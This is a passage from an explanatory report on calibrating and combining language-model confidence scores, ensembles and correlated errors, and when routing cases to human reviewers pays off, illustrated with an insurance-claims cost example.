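| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |

The stated confidence had one of the lowest calibration errors, yet no threshold on it reached 95% accuracy. It took only eight values across all 10,705 answers and stayed close to the model's overall accuracy, so it behaved much like the constant score of 0.8 in the insurance example. More surprisingly, the typed-decision model's highest scores also included too many wrong answers to meet a strict target, even though its scores varied smoothly and matched the observed accuracy well.

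Platt scaling brought the ECE of every score down to 0.02 or less, which removed the apparent advantage of the scores that had started with a low ECE. The hidden-state classifier's Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of all, while the stated confidence stayed at 0.15. The classifier had been underconfident, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers.

The small model was right about as often as the insurer's, so the insurer's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much money these differences are worth. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would cost $140,000 a day, including the cost of errors that remain after review. With 62.1% coverage at 95% accuracy, the total falls to about $115,000. With the best text classifier, which has 22.7% coverage, it is about $131,000. Using the stated confidence saves nothing, because every claim still goes to a reviewer.

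The hidden-state classifier also made better use of reviewers' time. Of the answers it sent to review, 43% were wrong, compared with 24% of those the best text classifier sent and 19% of all answers.

### What happens on new datasets

On the six new datasets, the hidden-state classifier still ranked answers best, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.82. But its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, about a third of the original figure. That is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the new threshold using the same answers on which they measured coverage. If an organisation had kept the old threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of its accepted answers would have dropped from 95% to 88%, and the scores would not have revealed the drop.

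The language model was right on only 65% of the new questions, and a lower starting accuracy makes a 95% target harder to reach. The scores also shifted between datasets, so at the 0.5 threshold the classifier accepted 94% of the correct answers in one dataset but only 21% in another, made up of questions about school textbooks. The study's results do not show how much of the lost coverage came from each cause.

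There are other reasons not to treat 62.1% as a forecast. The result held up (61.9%) when the researchers chose thresholds on one part of the test answers and measured coverage on the rest, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task. That model both produced the stated confidence and acted as the judge, so the study doesn't show how a larger model would do in either role. The trained classifiers had learned from tens of thousands of similar questions, while the other methods had no such training. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and have not published their code.

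### Errors that the model repeats

Wang's study of financial questions includes the source of confidence scores that Alves and Vermeersch left out. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters found the relevant figures in extracts from company filings and calculated a result, such as a percentage change. For each question, Wang compared the model's original answer with eight new ones.

An answer gets the highest possible agreement score, 1.0, when all eight samples agree on it. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets, 15% to 23% of these answers were wrong, depending on the model. An insurer that acted on every unanimous answer could therefore make an error in more than one in five of those cases.

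Agreement cannot rank the answers within this group because they all have the same score. Token log-probability and P(True) helped little, and the better of the two had a ROC-AUC between 0.55 and 0.62 on FinQA. A hidden-state classifier reached 0.70 to 0.77. It improved most on the other methods when the model had found the right figures but calculated wrongly, or had reported an increase as a decrease.

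Two of Wang's controls help interpret that lead. A network with random weights has learned nothing about finance or language, but a classifier trained on its hidden states still reached about 0.63 in a pilot test over all answers. Features of the text such as its length or vocabulary can apparently predict some errors, so 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. In the other control, a classifier that used the hidden state from before the model began its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the unanimous answers, so much of what the classifier detects seems to be the difficulty of the question, with a smaller part coming from the answer.

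Wang also measured how many errors reviewers would catch if they could check only 20% of all answers, starting with the most doubtful. For Qwen3-8B, the model with the most unanimous errors, they would catch 45% of errors using the hidden-state classifier, 37% using P(True) and 20% by picking answers at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, they would catch only slightly more with the classifier than with P(True) (38% against 36%). That model rarely gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and its outputs alone were a better guide to when it was wrong.

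The classifiers did not transfer well between the two datasets, even though both consist of questions about company accounts. A classifier trained on one lost 0.07 to 0.16 in ROC-AUC on the other, and usually did worse than the scores that need no training. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier lost less on new datasets, possibly because it was trained on more than ten times as many answers. An insurer that trained a classifier on motor claims would be unwise to use it for travel claims without testing it on those first.

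Agreement between samples gave mixed results. Over all answers, including those on which the samples disagreed, it beat the hidden-state classifier in three of Wang's six combinations of model and dataset. Hayes and colleagues tried several sampling methods on difficult reasoning questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, but the results were close to chance and did not improve with more samples. The same methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

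### Stated confidence in larger models

Stated confidence looks better in other tests. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The researchers wrote the questions and kept them private, so the models could not have seen them in training.

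Someone who guesses among four options and gives every guess a confidence of 0.25 can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing, even though they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

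Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was right 76% of the time. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.76, its Brier score would have been 0.182. Its stated confidence must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

The choice of questions probably made this easier. A quarter of them were calculations that nearly all the models handled well, and another quarter had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can get a good Brier score by recognising which kind of question it has been given. Claims files may not divide so clearly into easy and unanswerable cases.

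Stated confidence did much worse in tests by Hayes and colleagues, who chose 20 collections of questions that strong models often get wrong. On 1,953 answers, stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.30. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.03. The researchers' text classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86.

Part of that gap may come from information that the stated confidence did not use. The classifier received labels naming the model and the question collection, so it could learn that a certain model often fails at a certain kind of question. Without the labels, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.81, still far above that of the stated confidence. The classifier also ranked right answers above wrong ones when several models had answered the same question differently, so it did not rely only on the question's difficulty. However, a classifier given the model's name could do some of this by favouring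 the stronger models.

The text classifier worked fairly well on models outside its training set, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81 across 13 of them. Its calibration was worse, with an overall ECE of 0.26 on four open models, but Platt scaling with 100 graded answers from each model reduced this to 0.08. Most organisations could realistically collect 100 graded answers, but not 75,000.

### Forecasts for unsolved mathematics

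An extreme case of overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because they were already solved or their statements were faulty. They verified the successful results with Lean, a proof-checking program, although some of the Lean proofs assume certain geometric facts.

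The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 0.5 to every problem. Its probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an ROC-AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done better following the ranking than choosing at random, but the probabilities would have badly misled them.

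The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine successes. By a standard approximation, the true ROC-AUC could be between about 0.5 and 0.9. Some of the solved problems also shared a method, which further weakens the evidence. The design favoured overconfidence too, since the model selected the problems for which its own estimate was high, and such a selection tends to include those whose chances it overestimated most.

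### Model size, task and metric

Size explains some of the disagreement between these studies. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model in a family had the better Brier score within each generation, and a 2-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. More computation when answering also seemed to help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.117 at its standard one, although the high setting was no better, at 0.121. But size can't explain all of the disagreement, because large models' stated confidence was still poor on Hayes and colleagues' difficult questions and on the open conjectures.

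The task probably matters at least as much. A score ranks answers more easily when the cases range from trivial to impossible than when they are all difficult. Most of the studies had the model assess an answer it had already produced, but Khaitan and colleagues asked it for a forecast before it attempted the problem. That forecast has to allow for everything that might go wrong in a long piece of work.

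ECE can hide the difference. Alves and Vermeersch's small model had an ECE of 0.07 for its stated confidence, almost the same as the 0.069 that Claude Opus 4.6 got in ConfidenceBench. But the small model's Brier score was about what a constant score would have got, while Claude's was much better than that. ConfidenceBench reports neither ROC-AUC nor coverage at a fixed accuracy, so an insurer cannot work out from even its best results how many claims it could settle without review.

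### Training a model to state its confidence

An organisation that can change the model's weights can also train it to give better numbers. A common method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that depends on the stated confidence p:

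- right answer: 2p − p²
- wrong answer: −p²

If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p², which simplifies to 2qp − p². This is highest when p equals q, as with any proper scoring rule. The best achievable reward is then q², so training also favours more accurate answers.

On factual questions, this training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given a confidence above 0.7, which the researchers call strongly overconfident errors, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the new accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to give right answers higher confidence, on average, than wrong ones.

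That doesn't always happen. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an equivalent reward. ECE fell, but ROC-AUC did not improve. They attribute this to how the model stated its confidence before training. Each of the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and its confidence stayed high even when it was wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that almost never writes 0.2 gets almost no training on when 0.2 would be right. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

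Their remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, they collect 50 answers and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 40% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The model then practises on equal numbers of examples for each target. Across 16 sets of test questions, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

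*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one confidence score before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The training target for the first score is the share of attempts at that question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. On a mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method with a single score, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. The method also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on two question sets from outside mathematics, though not on a third. An organisation with a review queue could use the first score to send cases the model is unlikely to solve straight to a reviewer, without first paying for a long answer.

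## Combining several models

An organisation can run several models on each case and combine their outputs into one answer and one confidence score, instead of relying on a single model's score. Whether this is worth paying for depends mostly on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Averaging and voting

Suppose three models put the probability that a claim is valid at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives 0.6.

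Another way is to average the *log-odds*. The odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability against it, so 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the same logit that Platt scaling uses. The log-odds of the three predictions are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Their average is 0.59, which converts back to a probability of 0.64.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to predictions close to 0 or 1 than averaging probabilities does. If one model gives 0.999 and another gives 0.3, the average probability is 0.65, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.95. This makes the combined prediction better if the first model's near-certainty is justified, and worse if the model is overconfident. A prediction of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and would override every other model, so an organisation that uses this method has to cap the predictions first.

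*Majority voting* needs only the models' answers, so it also works with models that return no probabilities. Here, the vote is two to one for paying. Each vote counts equally, whether the model's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. The share of models that agree can serve as a rough confidence score, but with three models and two possible answers it can only be two-thirds or 1. A stricter rule accepts an output only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this rule to computer code written by language models. An insurer could likewise act on unanimous answers and send the rest to review.

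*Weighted voting* gives more accurate models more influence. If the two possible answers are equally common and the models err independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), the log-odds that it is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best model always outvotes the other two. An unweighted majority would be right only 79% of the time. Adding weaker models to an unweighted vote can therefore reduce accuracy even when their errors are independent.

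### How averaging reduces error

Averaging probabilities comes with a guarantee. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual models. If p_i is the prediction of model i, m is the average of the k predictions and y is the outcome (1 or 0), then:

(m − y)² = (1/k) Σ (p_i − y)² − (1/k) Σ (p_i − m)²

The formula follows from writing p_i − y as (p_i − m) + (m − y), squaring it and averaging over the models. The cross term, 2(p_i − m)(m − y), averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel. The last term in the formula is the *spread*, or variance, of the predictions.

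If the claim is valid, the squared errors of the three predictions are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The spread is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The squared error of the average prediction is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which equals (1 − 0.6)².

The spread doesn't depend on the outcome. If the claim is invalid, the average squared error is 0.42 and the squared error of the average prediction is 0.36, again 0.06 lower. But the guarantee covers only the comparison with a typical member of the ensemble. When the claim is valid, the model that predicted 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, far lower than that of the average prediction. The guarantee also doesn't cover majority votes or how often the combined answer is right.

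Three predictions of 0.6 have the same average as predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the same squared error of 0.16, but a spread of zero. The second and third models then add nothing to the first. The organisation should therefore store the individual predictions, or at least the spread, alongside the average.

The best-known use of averaging in neural networks is the *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. They trained the same network several times from different random starting values and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. The networks all learn from the same data but make somewhat different mistakes. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model several times, so ensembles of language models usually combine models from different companies.

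### Why an average can be underconfident

Suppose half of all claims are valid. One model estimates from the repair invoice that a claim has a 0.8 probability of being valid. Another independently estimates 0.8 from the photographs. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify a probability higher than the average of 0.8. Each multiplies the odds that the claim is valid by 4, so even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

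If two models each give a claim a 0.8 probability of being valid, averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds gives 0.8. Adding the log-odds gives 0.94, but that is right only if the models' evidence is independent and the claim was equally likely to be valid or invalid beforehand. If both models had read the same invoice, the second would add nothing and 0.8 would be correct. It would also be correct if 80% of all claims were valid, because neither score would then add any information about this one. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these situations applies.

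The effect on routing can be large. Suppose the insurer uses two such models, each giving every claim a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. Each is perfectly calibrated, so it is right 80% of the time. Because their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of claims, and 94% of those answers are right. On the other 32%, the average probability is 0.5, so either answer is equally likely to be right.

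The combined answers are still right only 80% of the time, but they fall into two very different groups, depending on whether the models agree. When the models agree, the average gives a confidence of 0.8, when it should be 0.94. The average therefore has an expected calibration error of 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10, although each model had an error of zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the insurer would send all 10,000 claims to review, at a daily cost of $140,000. If it recalibrated the average first, it would act on 6,800 claims without review, and the daily cost would fall to $124,800.

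Averaging the scores of overconfident models can improve calibration because it makes the scores less extreme. The combined score still has to be tested for calibration, even if the individual models tested well.

Models can also share an error, which averaging does not remove. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three language models to grade the diagnoses of ten others and took the mean of their grades. The three graders agreed so closely that using the median instead made no clear difference, yet they were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers corrected the grades using 300 expert scores.

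### The effective number of votes

The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is correct in 90% of cases, and with nine it is correct in 98%.

Models that fail on the same cases gain much less. To measure the loss, record a 1 for each model's error and a 0 for each correct answer, then work out how much the average of these numbers varies from case to case. If each model's errors have variance v and every pair of models has correlation r, the variance of the average is

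(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)rv] = v × [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

The first term in the brackets comes from the k individual variances and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The average of n independent votes would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlation differs between pairs of models, r is the mean. With no correlation, k models are worth k votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so no number of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 can be worth more than 2.5 votes. The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for respondents who resemble each other.

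The number measures how much independent variation a panel contains. It does not measure accuracy, and a panel of two good models may outperform a panel of nine poor ones.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

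The mean correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.391, so their combined votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Any five of the models were equivalent to 1.96 on average, so the last four added little. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If the models' errors had been independent, about 99.98% would have been correct. An organisation that acted only on unanimous answers would cover 32% of cases with an error rate of 9%. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority answer was correct on only 63.1% of the other pairs.

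Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task that involves choosing the better of two explanations for a story (AlphaNLI), and on one that involves choosing the better of two chatbot responses (RewardBench). The table compares the majority vote with the most accurate single model, with a vote weighted by each model's accuracy, and with a simulation in which the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently:

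| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Weighted vote | Majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel matched the best model on one task and did worse on three. Weighting barely helped. A method that sets the weights from the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

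The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best model from the same answers used to score it. An organisation has to choose its model in advance, and a panel offers some protection against a bad choice, since the best model changed from task to task. Qwen3-32B led on the main test, for example, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI.

Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

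Changing the prompt or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven developers was equivalent to 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine models.

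The limit also applies to larger panels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three language tasks and found that together they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by this measure. The models' split of votes reproduced the split among a hundred people as well as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people did, depending on the task.

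Choosing models that complement each other may help more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. With the right replacements, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Dropping a strong model can make sense if another strong model makes the same mistakes. However, the researchers chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

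### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models give different wrong answers to the same question, comparing them reveals a problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer instead. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

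Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models make the same errors, because wrong options in an exam are rarely equally tempting, and human candidates would also tend to pick the same ones. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. Part of the reason may be that strong models mostly fail on questions that are unusually misleading or have a wrong answer key. Whatever the reason, an organisation that builds a panel from the top of a leaderboard should expect the models' errors to be less independent than the number of brands suggests.

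*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't show which model to believe, and with 15 models and only a few options, one will often be right by luck.

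### Panels that outperform a single model

A panel can still be better than the single model an organisation would otherwise use, and cheaper. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, asked three fairly small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. They compared the majority verdict with that of GPT-4, then the usual choice for this work. To measure agreement with human judges they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

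| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. But most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4. The panel was only slightly better than its best member on two sets, and slightly worse than its best member, Haiku, on the third. GPT-4's score on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink, so the original prompt accounts for much of its low score there. The researchers work for Cohere, which makes Command R.

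Pooling the panel's verdicts also reduced the tendency of individual models to judge their own answers most leniently. An insurer whose claims model judges its own answers has a similar reason to add a model from another family, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for ensembles. The study used 15 open models and 11 sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each team answered every question about 40 times, with the attempts divided equally among its members. The most common answer became the team's answer, and the degree of agreement served as the confidence score. For comparison, each member also answered every question alone, with as many attempts as the whole team had.

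Of 586 teams whose members were strong and had similar scores on a separate set of tasks, 92% were more accurate than their best member, and 92% had a higher ROC-AUC. The average improvements were small, at 1.3% for accuracy and 1.8% for ROC-AUC. The 586 results are far from independent because all the teams were drawn from the same 15 models and answered the same questions.

How similar the models were in ability seems to explain part of the difference from the nine-judge study. On that study's main test, the models had fairly similar error rates and the panel kept up with its best member. On SNLI, where one model was much better than the panel, the other models sometimes outvoted it when it was right. Till and colleagues also gathered many answers from each model, which shows its uncertainty in more detail than a single vote does. But the two studies used different tasks, and neither tested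 these explanations directly.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can help reviewers choose which cases to check, even when combining the models barely improves accuracy. A second model may expose an error that the first one makes every time.

In Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, three language models read news articles and decided whether 1,189 events that people had bet on had happened. Each model was right on 81% to 82% of the questions, and the majority vote was right on 82.9%. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

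Disagreement nevertheless separated the cases well. When all three models agreed, 88.3% of the answers were right, compared with 57.8% when they split two to one. Each model also stated its confidence. Combining the two signals gives four groups, split at the median average confidence of 0.91:

| Vote | Average confidence | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.9% |
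| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.5% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.2% |

A rule based on confidence alone would have accepted the answers to the 609 questions in the two high-confidence groups, and 94.7% of those answers were right. Also requiring the models to be unanimous removes 46 of these answers, 20 of which were wrong. This lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 5.3% to 2.1%, while coverage drops only from 51% to 47%. A rule based on average confidence would have accepted those 20 wrong answers if the average hid the disagreement between models.

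Letting the models discuss their answers did not help. In a second version, each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer, and the final vote was right on only 76.1% of questions. Kota's explanation is that confidently wrong models persuaded the others. But of the 88 answers that changed, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two correct answers can't explain a drop of nearly seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have existed before the discussion began.

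A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They calculated the answer's token log-probability score from the second model's probabilities instead of the first's, and treated a low score as a sign of error. This method requires access to the second model's token probabilities, but reading an answer takes less computation than generating one.

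On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school mathematics the difference was smaller, 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without reference text, the first model's own uncertainty did better, at 0.78 against 0.75. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with reference text, the measure's ROC-AUC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. All the models they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

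Having the second model write a full answer and comparing it with the first model's answer worked better, though it took more computation. For pairs of models that differed by more than five percentage points in accuracy, this comparison had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on mathematics. The mathematics figure is high because some pairs were very unequal, with the checking model right on 90% of the problems and the model it checked on only 24%. An organisation that already runs a much better model on every case could use that model's answers instead.

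### Testing whether an ensemble earns its cost

An organisation should compare an ensemble with the best single model it could use for the same money. Comparing the ensemble with its average member favours the ensemble, because the squared error of the members' averaged prediction can't exceed their average squared error. The organisation should use one set of labelled cases to pick the best single model, set any voting weights, recalibrate both systems' scores and choose their thresholds. It should then compare the two systems on a separate set.

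Comparing the accuracy of an ensemble and a single model requires only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the ensemble gets right, and c the number that only the single model gets right. If the two were equally accurate, chance would usually keep the difference between b and c within about 2 × √(b + c).

This test casts doubt on the gain in the prediction-market study. The overlaps in the models' errors imply that the majority vote and the best single model disagreed on about 44 questions. The majority vote was right on about 25 of these and the single model on about 19, a lead of about 6, which is well within the 13 that chance could produce. Kota reports that a vote weighted by confidence was the most accurate method, at 83.4%, but its lead of 12 questions over the best single model is borderline at best.

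An ensemble that is no more accurate than a single model can still improve the choice of which answers to review. The insurer's single model has a coverage of 60%, and the total daily cost is $116,000. Suppose adding two models raised coverage to 70% while 95% of the unreviewed answers remained correct. Each extra claim decided without review would cost $10 in expected errors, instead of $14 for a review and the errors it misses. With 1,000 such claims a day, the insurer would save $4,000 a day, or $0.40 for each of its 10,000 claims.

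Now suppose the ensemble left coverage at 60% but sent more of the errors to reviewers, so that 200 errors a day escaped review instead of 300. The insurer would save $20,000 a day, or $2 per claim. If the two extra models together cost $0.50 per claim, the insurer would lose $1,000 a day with the ensemble that shortens the queue and save $15,000 a day with this one.

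## When a human reviewer improves the decision

The insurer example has so far assumed that reviewers are right on 96% of the claims they check, slightly better than the model on its most confident answers. Real reviewers may be less accurate. Some are less accurate than the model they check, in which case review adds errors as well as cost.

### The condition on accuracy

Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer, after seeing the model's answer, is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. If the model is right on a fraction m of those cases and the reviewer on a fraction h, each review changes the expected number of correct decisions by h − m.

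Suppose the insurer's reviewers were right on 90% of claims in both groups:

| Confidence score | Claims | Errors without review | Errors with review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 300 | 600 | +300 |
| 0.575 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 400 | −1,300 |

Reviewing the weaker claims removes 1,300 errors a day, while reviewing the stronger ones adds 300. When the scores are calibrated, m equals the confidence score c, so a review changes expected accuracy by h − c. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, reviewing any claim scored above 0.9 lowers expected accuracy. Muric and Minton value a review at min{p, 1 − p}, which is the same formula with a perfect reviewer (h = 1), so in their model a review never lowers expected accuracy.

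A review can meet the condition and still cost more than it saves. The original reviewers, who are right on 96% of claims, would remove 60 errors a day from the 0.95 group. That would save $12,000, but the reviews would cost $36,000.

The condition is stricter than it looks when the model is good, because most of what the reviewer sees is already right. Let r be the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. With two possible answers,

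h = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)r

and h exceeds m only when (1 − m)r is greater than ms. In the 0.95 group there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. A reviewer who catches half the errors there does net harm by spoiling more than 2.6% of the right answers. In the 0.575 group, the same reviewer could spoil up to 37% of the right answers before doing net harm.

An average for all cases can also mislead. Suppose the reviewers' 90% accuracy came from being right on 96% of the stronger claims and 81% of the weaker ones. Review would then help in both groups, cutting errors from 300 to 240 on the stronger claims and from 1,700 to 760 on the weaker ones. A difference like this is likely because people tend to struggle with the cases that are hard for the model. Konuk, Welch and colleagues found in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that doctors also made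 more errors on the scans about which a model was least certain, although they still did better than the model on those scans.

Finally, the reviewer's accuracy alone may differ from their accuracy after seeing the model's answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

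| Task | People alone | AI alone | People shown the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points. That would look like a success in a test that compared people with and without AI, but accepting the AI's answers unchecked would have been even more accurate. On the birds, people were better than the AI at the task and apparently also knew when to ignore it.

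### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold relies on an estimate of the model's accuracy alone, while *learning to defer* also estimates the reviewer's. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a model to reduce the whole system's errors, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's errors on the cases it passes on. A model trained this way can concentrate on the cases that reviewers handle badly.

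Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag set out the ideal rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020):

defer if P(reviewer is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

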